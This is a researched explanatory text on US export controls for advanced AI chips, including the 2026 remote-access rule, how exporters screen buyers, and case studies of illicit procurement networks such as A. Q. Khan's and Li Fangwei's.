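The same month, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies and a cap on the total for most other countries. Buyers outside the embargoed countries could have ordered up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The rule also created the first control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

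The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, reported that BIS said the rule stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had also opposed the rule. BIS promised to repeal it formally, which took another eighteen months.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the change on 13 January, and the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into effect two days later.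 Exporting an H200 to China still requires a licence, but officials now weigh each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These numbers follow existing products closely. The most powerful chip that the rule names, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900. To qualify, the exporter must certify that:

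- the chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States before export.

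The applicant must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have parent companies there. The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must go to the United States for testing before it can go to China. The 50% cap rises with American sales, so there is no fixed limit on numbers. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

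Oddly, under this policy officials judge a Chinese company's request for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai on its merits, but start from a presumption of denial if its subsidiary in Malaysia asks for the same chips.

Between May 2025 and May 2026 it was unclear whether such a subsidiary needed a licence. The October 2023 rules had required one for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. The AI Diffusion Rule changed the wording, and its suspension left exporters unsure which version applied. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*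 (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that operators otherwise obeying the rules could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice".

In July the government loosened the rules elsewhere, giving approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates access to advanced chips without a licence.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

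None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. Suppose a Malaysian firm bought 1,000 H100s, installed them in Malaysia and leased them over the internet to an AI developer in Beijing. The chips would stay in Malaysia and belong to the Malaysian firm, but the developer could train a model on them much as if they were in its own building. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes one such supplier, Megaspeed. The Singapore company provides Chinese firms with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

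BIS released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Such a rule has legal force before the agency takes comments. The rule follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" throughout, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

Its central provision introduces a licence requirement for any company that exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

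The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is about 333 B200s, or fewer than five of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia sells. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. A customer renting just under the limit in H100s could do the same amount of computing in about five months. Leading models now take far more, so the limit allows modest training runs and much everyday use but rules out training a leading model at one rented site.

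TPP measures speed, so the limit does not depend directly on how much computing a customer does. As written, a customer who rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, while one who rents 700 for a year does not.

The rule adds linked data centres together to stop operators from dividing a large cluster into small ones on paper. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one. The law firm advises companies to consider submitting comments on the limit and on how sites are added together, and suggests that operators assess whether to separate the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

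The licence requirement continues after delivery. If the Malaysian firm buys its chips for local customers and later leases more than the limit to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. A supplier also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server. US rules usually exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

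The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, so renting remains possible with permission. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, because it considers them less of a threat. This exemption could be hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and an operator may not know which its customer is doing.

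A data centre that was already supplying such customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

The second main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. The exemption covers only this destination licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need permission to supply a Chinese customer above the limit. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

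The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It also tightened the foundry due diligence rule for chip designers in countries to which exports of advanced chips need a licence, leaving them fewer ways to show that a design is harmless. With the five additions, the tighter rule can now affect a start-up in Singapore.

### Arguments over the remote-access rule

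The case for the rule is that AI developers can get the computation they need by renting chips as well as by buying them. Without the rule, each tightening of the controls on shipments gives Chinese companies another reason to rent. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to treat remote access more like physical shipments. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, likewise describes the rule as closing a loophole.

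Some people accept that aim but doubt that a strict limit on renting serves it. A rented chip stays outside China, and its owner can monitor how heavily a customer uses it and cut the customer off. Neither is possible once the chip is in a Chinese company's building. They think Washington has its priorities backwards if it licenses H200s for China while restricting rental of the same chips in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had already described the two policies in early 2026 as sending "mixed signals". But the owner earns money from the customer and so has little reason to monitor closely, at least while the law does not require it.

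*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, supported some restrictions but warned just before the rule came out that badly designed ones would damage American interests. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship existing orders. Banks reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. These reports cover only the disruption in the first two weeks, and licences may eventually release some of the goods, so it is too early to know whether any loss will last.

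According to the same analysis, Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that goes from an American supplier to a data centre in Texas.

Industry's sharpest objection concerns BIS's earlier position on remote access. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm concludes that before November 2026 the rules did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips could not be exported. Many operators built their businesses on that reading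 of the rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and points out that exporting advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China already required a licence. If "for" covers a chip that a Malaysian company buys to serve a Chinese tenant, some past exports were illegal despite the 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". Operators could face penalties for what they did before November if the government's reading is right. Under industry's reading, the rule is new law, and past deployments matter only if they continue beyond the 90 days.

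Congress appears to have shared industry's view. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, told colleagues that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to Tang. The House passed the bill, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered rented chips. Other chip proposals before Congress in 2026 included the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips after sale, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. BIS had warned in May 2025 that cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence, but it tied the warning to weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, which is much narrower than requiring a licence for rentals in general.

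BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS still has to apply the rule, and will accept comments on the 12,000,000 limit until 19 January 2027, about a month before existing data centres must have their licences.

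## Judging a buyer and a licence application

The selling company does most of the checking on an export before any official hears of the order. It works out what the item is, who is buying it and whether the customer's explanation makes sense, and it applies for a licence only if the rules seem to require one. Officials reviewing applications therefore never see the sales that a company wrongly decided needed no licence.

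Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order from a two-year-old company in Kuala Lumpur for 40 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The company says the servers will run scheduling software for ports.

### What the exporter checks

The exporter begins by classifying the item. The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold for entry 3A090.a, and servers containing such chips come under a companion entry, 4A090. A company that is unsure can ask BIS for a formal classification. Since November 2026 these servers have needed a licence for Malaysia unless the recipient is an American company, so the Texas firm will have to apply. It still has to check the buyer, because it must vouch for the facts in its application.

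Next it screens the parties, comparing the names and addresses of the buyer, the end user, the freight forwarder and any middleman with government lists. Besides the Entity List, BIS keeps a Military End-User List and an Unverified List of firms whose legitimacy it could not confirm. The Treasury has its own sanctions lists. Screening software also looks for near matches, since a Chinese name can have several English spellings, and an employee decides whether each match is real. A clean result proves little, because a new front company will not be on any list.

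The exporter traces who owns the buyer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe commercial platforms that search corporate filings for links to listed companies. They rate this kind of check as moderately effective. It can expose a hidden owner before a sale, but it cannot show what the buyer later does with the chips.

The stated use has to fit both the business and the quantity. Forty of these servers would probably cost more than $10 million and draw about 400 kilowatts at full load. A scheduling company with a dozen employees would have trouble explaining either figure, and the exporter can ask to see the data centre lease and the electricity contract. But a front company can declare a business that fits its order, which may be why Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low.

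Finally, the exporter checks the route and the payment. It should ask questions if the servers are being shipped to Malaysia through a warehouse in Hong Kong, or if the money comes from a company that is not named in the order. The invoice, purchase order and end-use statement should also agree on the parties, quantities and destination. Buyers can forge documents, so checking them works mainly against less sophisticated buyers.

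Many chips pass through several companies before they reach their users. Nvidia sells to server builders, which may sell to one of a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. The reseller may be the only company that deals with the end user. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

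### Knowledge and red flags

Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company knows something if it is certain of it or aware of "a high probability" that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning others. To prove that the Texas firm knew the servers were going to China, a prosecutor therefore does not need an email in which the firm admits it.

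Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter may accept what a customer tells it if nothing about the sale looks odd. If there is a red flag, the company must inquire. Unless it finds an innocent explanation, it must drop the sale or put all the facts before BIS in a licence application. It also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff not to ask where the goods are going. Without this ban, the law would favour companies that ask fewer questions, since the answers can be used as evidence against them later.

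The guidance lists common red flags, including these:

- The customer will not say what the item is for, or whether it will stay in the country.
- The item does not suit the buyer's business. BIS gives the example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers.
- The customer offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
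- The final destination is a freight forwarder, or the shipping route makes no commercial sense.

In May 2025 BIS published further guidance for AI chips, telling exporters to look closely at customers who began buying advanced chips only after the controls of October 2022, and at those whose headquarters or parent company the exporter cannot establish. Another red flag is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. Checking the power supply is especially useful because it is hard to fake, and a company that plans to send its servers elsewhere has no reason to pay for it.

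None of these signs proves diversion. The company in Kuala Lumpur is two years old, so it could not have bought chips before October 2022, but neither could any honest start-up of the same age.

### Companies owned by listed firms

Until September 2025 the Entity List applied only to the companies it named. A listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and an exporter could sell to the subsidiary without the special licence, provided the exporter did not know that the goods would go on to the parent. BIS then had to find the subsidiary and add it to the list, and by then the parent could have set up another.

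According to BIS's *News and Updates*, a change announced on 29 September 2025 would automatically extend the restrictions on firms on the Entity List or the Military End-User List to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them. Listed owners' shares were added together, so a buyer owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another would be covered. A significant minority holding by a listed firm became a red flag.

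Under the rule, BIS no longer had to name every subsidiary, but exporters had to establish exact shareholdings from foreign records, which may be incomplete or out of date. Owners can also get around a fixed percentage, as chip designers got around fixed performance limits. A listed owner can reduce its stake to 49% or put some of the shares in a friend's name. The red flag for minority holdings covers part of this gap, but only if the exporter can find out about the holding.

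The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. So in December 2026 the Entity List again does not cover a subsidiary that BIS has not named, even if a listed company owns all of it.

The extension seems to have more to do with trade talks than with how well the rule worked. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to the truce between the two countries. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, to carry out what the two sides agreed in their eighth round of talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Both suspensions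 expire at about the same time.

Exporters of AI chips still have to trace ownership, because under the remote-access rule a Chinese parent company can trigger a licence requirement even if it is not on any list.

### How US agencies decide

BIS reviews most applications with the departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a 1995 executive order, it has nine days to refer an application to them, and they then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce official, considers the other departments' views but does not have to follow the majority.

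A department that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at the level of assistant secretary vote. It can then appeal to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, not counting time officials spend waiting for information from the applicant.

The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy officials apply. For companies on the Entity List, they usually start with a presumption of denial, so the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, they ask narrower questions. For example, when BIS eased its policy on Belarus's state airline in September 2025, it told reviewers to determine whether parts were for the commercial passenger fleet and to guard against diversion to other uses.

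Officials can also approve a sale with conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report where the goods are. The H200 licences for China carry several such conditions. BIS can set similar limits through its general licensing policy. In August 2025 it withdrew a standing permission that had let a few foreign chipmakers bring most American equipment into their Chinese factories without individual licences. BIS said it intended to approve licences to keep those factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. This policy can be hard to apply because a replacement part may also be an upgrade.

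### Why most alarms are false

Diversion is probably rare among all the sales that exporters screen, and this limits what any check can do. Take an invented case in which companies make 100,000 sales and 500 of them are diversions. A check catches 80% of the diversions and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sales:

- 500 × 0.80 = 400 diversions caught
- 99,500 × 0.05 = 4,975 false alarms

The check produces 5,375 flags, of which 400, or about 7%, are real. Another 100 diversions pass unnoticed.

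If each flag takes an analyst one day to resolve, clearing them all will take about 24 full-time analysts, who will spend roughly eleven months of the year on honest customers. An analyst who sees a dozen innocent buyers for every guilty one may well start to close cases quickly. The checks will also delay the 4,975 honest customers, some of whom will buy elsewhere.

Catching more diversions would hardly raise the share of flagged sales that are real diversions. If the check caught all 500, the share would be only 9%. If it still caught 400 but flagged 1% of honest sales instead of 5%, the share would rise to 29%.

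A second check can help or hurt, depending on how the exporter combines it with the first. The table assumes that the two checks are equally accurate and that their errors are unrelated.

| Method | Diversions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| Flag a sale if either check does | 480 | 9,701 | 5% |
| Use the second check only on sales the first has flagged | 320 | 249 | 56% |

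The last method leaves 569 cases for full investigation instead of 5,375, but it misses 180 diversions instead of 100. It makes sense when the second check is expensive, as a visit to the buyer can be, and when investigators have little time. For a small number of very sensitive sales, flagging on either check may be worth the extra work.

Mistakes in successive checks on a buyer are often related. A front company with well-prepared papers will pass a second document check as easily as the first, so the second check needs to use different evidence, such as an electricity bill or what a visitor finds at the address.

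BIS has little capacity to do this itself. Avellar and Grunewald call its budget relatively small and its technology outdated, and doubt that the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. They propose that accredited private auditors review how well exporters check their customers, and that language models do much of the document review. No such accreditation system exists yet. Faster document review would save labour but would not detect a convincing forgery.

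### The approval of New Matrix

Before Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Commerce Department had to review the companies involved for national security risks. New Matrix passed and received permission to build the chips into servers. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) report in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of their New York Times investigation, that New Matrix's registered address in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing was empty, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The company was 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it.

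Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in Chinese corporate filings for businesses with ties to Wise Road, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the investigation. The Commerce Department put Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm, on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told The New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the listed server maker Inspur. New Matrix and Maginfra were among only about two dozen Chinese companies that Washington had approved to buy or handle H200s.

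The reporting does not show that New Matrix diverted any chips. A company may register at one address and operate from another, and the US government has not found that New Matrix is a front. BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. New Matrix may have handled few or no H200-family chips, because China has restricted imports of the H200 and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed chips of that family in China.

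Still, the approval looks like a failure of review. New Matrix was a new company with almost no public presence, and its owners had ties to a listed firm. Anyone who visited its address would have had reason to ask more. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, said she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

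The 50% rule might not have helped even if it had been in force, because a company can appear in the same corporate records as Wise Road without being half-owned by it. In any case, the H200 already needed a licence, so officials were free to consider the owners' connections and refuse.

Pressure from a senior official may have weakened some reviews. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by the news site The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pushed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two unnamed people said that in some cases he told staff to approve sales over the objections of other departments. Commerce can overrule the other departments at the first stage of the US procedure, but the procedure relies on them to appeal when they think the risk is serious. Stanciuc does not connect these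 cases to New Matrix, which had received its approval earlier in the year.

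## How procurement networks are organised

US officials review buyers such as New Matrix one at a time. If the buyer is a front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real end user, the people behind the purchase are elsewhere. A procurement network can include dozens of firms in a dozen countries, and most of them deal only with the next firm in the chain.

### Who does what, and who knows

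| Role | Task | Knowledge of the real purpose |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Decides what it needs and pays for it | Full |
| Purchasing office | Turns the engineers' needs into orders | Usually full |
| Broker | Finds sellers and connects people who do not know each other | Often enough to guess |
| Front company | Buys in its own name | The owner usually knows, the clerks may not |
| Manufacturer | Makes or sells the goods | Often none |
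| Freight forwarder | Books transport and files the papers | Often only what the papers say |
| Bank | Moves the money | Usually none |

The goods often pass through a trading hub such as Dubai, a port city that re-exports much of what it imports, where another shipment of machine parts attracts little notice. The payments look ordinary too. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reviewed cases in which networks paid by bank transfer, trade finance, cash or cheque.

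Even skilled people can work on a weapons programme without knowing whose it is. In 1986, engineers at one company designed four nuclear facilities, including a pilot plant for separating plutonium. They knew that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was. The designs went to Libya, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

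This ignorance protects both the network and the supplier. A workshop that believes it is making oilfield parts for a customer in Dubai has no reason to think a catch-all control applies, so it does not ask for a licence.

### A. Q. Khan's purchases for Pakistan

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network is the best documented because Libya, one of its customers, gave up its weapons programme and let inspectors in.

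Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked at a Dutch plant in Almelo that enriched uranium with gas centrifuges. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) quotes a Washington Post report that Khan left in 1975 with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant". The lists may have been as useful as the blueprints, since he would have known from them which firms could make the parts.

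India had tested a nuclear device the year before, and Pakistan wanted one too. Pakistani industry could not make centrifuges, so Khan, who soon ran the enrichment project at Kahuta near Islamabad, bought parts, materials and machines abroad, mostly in Europe. According to *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007), the state authorised and paid for these purchases but gave him great freedom in making them. This speech to the IAEA summarises a dossier that Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with Khan.

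Kinsella and Montgomery note in *Arms Supply and Proliferation Networks* that Khan could also use Pakistan's embassies and military transport, and had little to fear from officials once his goods reached a Pakistani port.

One of his contacts was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. After taking over his family's firm in 1985, Tahir won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, and through Khan he met the European middlemen. Much of what is public about the network comes from Tahir's statements to the Malaysian police, which the Inspector General of Police (2004) published. Tahir had reason to play down his part, but other evidence supports much of his account.

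### From buying to selling

By the mid-1980s Khan had designs and suppliers that other governments wanted. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, put his first major sale, to Iran, in 1987. The IAEA later learned that he had offered centrifuge technology to a Libyan official in January 1984. Libya turned him down because it lacked the trained people and industry it needed. Libya left this meeting out of the history it gave inspectors in 2003, and described it only after members of the network had told the inspectors about early contacts.

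Some of the goods were second-hand. Pakistan had replaced its first centrifuge model, the P1, with the more advanced P2, and Khan sold off the old machines. Tahir told the police that in 1994 or 1995 he shipped two containers of used centrifuges through Dubai to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

Khan said after his arrest that he had acted without his government's knowledge, which many experts doubted. Fitzpatrick places his activities on a spectrum from the purchases for Pakistan, which the state funded, to the sales to Libya, which were almost entirely private. Kinsella and Montgomery use this difference to explain why the centre of the business moved to Dubai. A private seller cannot count on embassies and military aircraft, and Dubai had a modern port and many foreign firms. But the network probably did not break completely with the state.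 According to Tahir, Khan told him that uranium and some centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya in 2001 or 2002, which would have been hard to arrange without help from officials.

### The workshops for Libya

Libya returned to Khan in 1989 and again in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It received two P2 machines in September 2000, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that a plant with 10,000 P2s could have made about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten bombs. A P2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts.

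The network decided to make centrifuge parts outside Pakistan and divided the work. Turkish businessmen supplied electrical equipment and aluminium castings, and a Swiss engineer prepared valves and other components, according to Tahir. Lathes and furnaces from Spain and Italy went to Libya for a factory called Workshop 1001, where the Libyans were to make centrifuge parts themselves. The IAEA named 13 countries in which firms or individuals had made or shipped goods for Libya, including Germany, Japan, South Africa and South Korea.

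The Malaysian workshop belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff and normally made parts for cars and oil equipment. Tahir brought it an order worth about 13 million ringgit and placed a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, in the factory. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not subject to export controls, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. It machined the metal into 14 types of component and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Staff told the police that Tinner took back his drawings when a part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. They believed his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets.

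The police concluded that SCOPE's managers thought they were supplying the oil and gas industry. That conclusion suited Malaysia, and the police also argued at length in their report that the country had broken no rules and that most of those involved were Europeans. The conclusion is still plausible, because Malaysia's own nuclear specialists could not confirm from police photographs that the parts came from a centrifuge. Albright and Hinderstein also think that many suppliers did not know what they were making, and add that the companies had little reason to check the stories Khan's associates told them.

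### The BBC China and Libya's disclosures

Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and from the late 1980s they saw signs that he was selling nuclear technology. American efforts to stop him failed, partly because the American and Pakistani governments had other priorities and partly because the agencies knew about only part of the network.

In October 2003 the United States and Britain arranged with Germany and Italy to divert the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto. The ship's owner cooperated fully, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Investigators took off five containers. The Malaysian police list more than 25,000 aluminium parts of nine types, in wooden boxes that still had SCOPE's logo on them. There were exactly 2,208 pieces of each of three types, which suggests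 sets for about 2,200 centrifuges, or a little over a fifth of Libya's order.

The agencies probably had help from inside the network. Urs Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about the delivery. Even so, the agencies missed centrifuge parts from Turkey on the same ship. Tahir told the police that two weeks after the seizure he forwarded another Turkish consignment, of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, and that it reached Libya without trouble.

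On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors found that it had started to install P1 centrifuges in groups but had not completed any group. The network had supplied it with about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Libya had also received many P2 parts but none of the rotating ones, so it could not have assembled a single P2 machine from them.

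Libya also handed over documents on how to build a nuclear weapon, which it had received in late 2001 or early 2002. Albright and Hinderstein write that the documents describe an implosion bomb, apparently a Chinese warhead tested on a missile in 1966, and that the drawings cover at least 95% of the design. Libya said it had not acted on the documents, and the IAEA found no sign that it had.

The inspectors obtained detailed records of Libya's payments and interviewed members of the network. They concluded that the centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. They also found that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic. Some members held weapons documents that were more up to date than a related document the IAEA had found in Iran, and nobody can be sure who has copies.

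Pakistan detained Khan early in 2004, after US Secretary of State Colin Powell warned President Musharraf that Washington was about to go public. Khan confessed to sales to Libya, Iran and North Korea and received a conditional pardon. Pakistan passed on information about him but did not let foreign investigators question him in person.

### Li Fangwei and Iran's missile materials

The United States accuses Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, of supplying Iran's ballistic missile programme. It sanctioned LIMMT, his company in the port of Dalian, in 2004. In April 2014 it named eight more businesses connected with him and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). Chinese databases suggested that the eight names belonged to only four companies.

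Four years later, *Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) found that Li was still active and that he, his family and his associates ran a network of companies exporting dual-use items from China to Iran and nearby countries. In 2023 US prosecutors charged one of those associates, Xiangjiang Qiao, over isostatic graphite, a heat-resistant form of carbon used in rocket nozzles. The indictment does not name the end users, but Cheng (2024), in *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program*, considers the Iranian customers to be the Revolutionary Guards, the state's Aerospace Industries Organization, or both.

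Khan had to coordinate workshops on several continents, whereas Li sells industrial materials from a country with many producers of them. He needs little more than companies to sell through, transport and a way to receive payment. His main advantage is being in China, where American police cannot arrest him. The Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group that published Cheng's study, calls China "complicit" in Iran's purchases. The case shows that Beijing has failed to stop Li for two decades, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing directs him.

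Li hides his business from customs officers, but researchers can still trace it because his companies have to register, advertise and sometimes go to court. Liu traced them through Chinese company registers, online classified advertisements, court records and trade data. Payments also exposed him, as the 2014 American case against him relied on dollar transfers that passed through US banks.

### Russia's purchases of microelectronics

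Russia's weapons industry used Western chips long before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. When the United States, the EU and their partners cut off direct sales, the industry needed many ordinary parts quickly, and it had the support of a government and a large economy.

Some of the buying went through dedicated networks. In December 2022 federal prosecutors in New York charged seven people over purchases for two Moscow companies, Serniya Engineering and Sertal. According to the indictment, Russian intelligence directed the companies. A liaison collected requests from military and intelligence customers, and staff in Moscow approved the funding and shipping. Another man bought from American firms through shell companies, and helpers in New Hampshire and New Jersey forwarded the goods. A man in Estonia took some of them into Russia. Estonian officers stopped him at the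 border in October 2022 with about 35 types of semiconductors and other components.

The United States had put Serniya under sanctions in March of that year, seven months before the arrest at the border. Russia did not depend on this network. Trade data show large flows of chips through ordinary trading companies in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, many of which had no link to Russian intelligence and saw a profitable market. Russia was their common customer, but no central figure like Khan organised the supply.

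### When removing one participant stops the flow

Researchers who study networks draw each participant as a point and each dealing as a line. In a star, every line runs to one central point, or hub, so removing the hub cuts off everyone else. In a dense network, most points connect directly to each other, so goods can take another path if one is removed. Kinsella and Montgomery note that investigators can map a dense network more easily, because each member leads them to several others, but must remove many more members to disrupt it.

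Members have to choose between efficiency and secrecy. A busy network with direct contacts delivers faster but creates more opportunities for detection. Khan's supplier network let him serve several countries, but it also gave intelligence agencies many clues.

Spare suppliers matter as much as the network's shape. Take an invented machine with ten essential parts, and suppose that officials stop any one supplier with a probability of 30%:

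- With one supplier for each part, the programme gets all ten with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.
- With three suppliers for each part, it misses a given part only if officials stop all three, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. It gets all ten with a probability of 0.973¹⁰, or about 76%.
- With three suppliers for nine parts and only one for the tenth, the probability is about 55%.

One part with a single source therefore undoes much of the benefit of having backup suppliers for the other parts. The calculation is valid only if officials stop each supplier independently. If all the suppliers ship through one forwarder in Dubai, a single raid can stop them all.

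Skill is often the hardest thing for a procurement network to replace. Much of what engineers know about making a centrifuge or a bomb work is tacit knowledge, which they learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Few people have this knowledge and fewer will sell it, so buyers depend on the same few sellers. *Ringing in Proliferation* (Montgomery, 2005) concludes that the most effective way to break up such networks is to target their hubs, meaning supplier states such as Pakistan. Montgomery recommends combining benefits with credible threats and opposes regime change.

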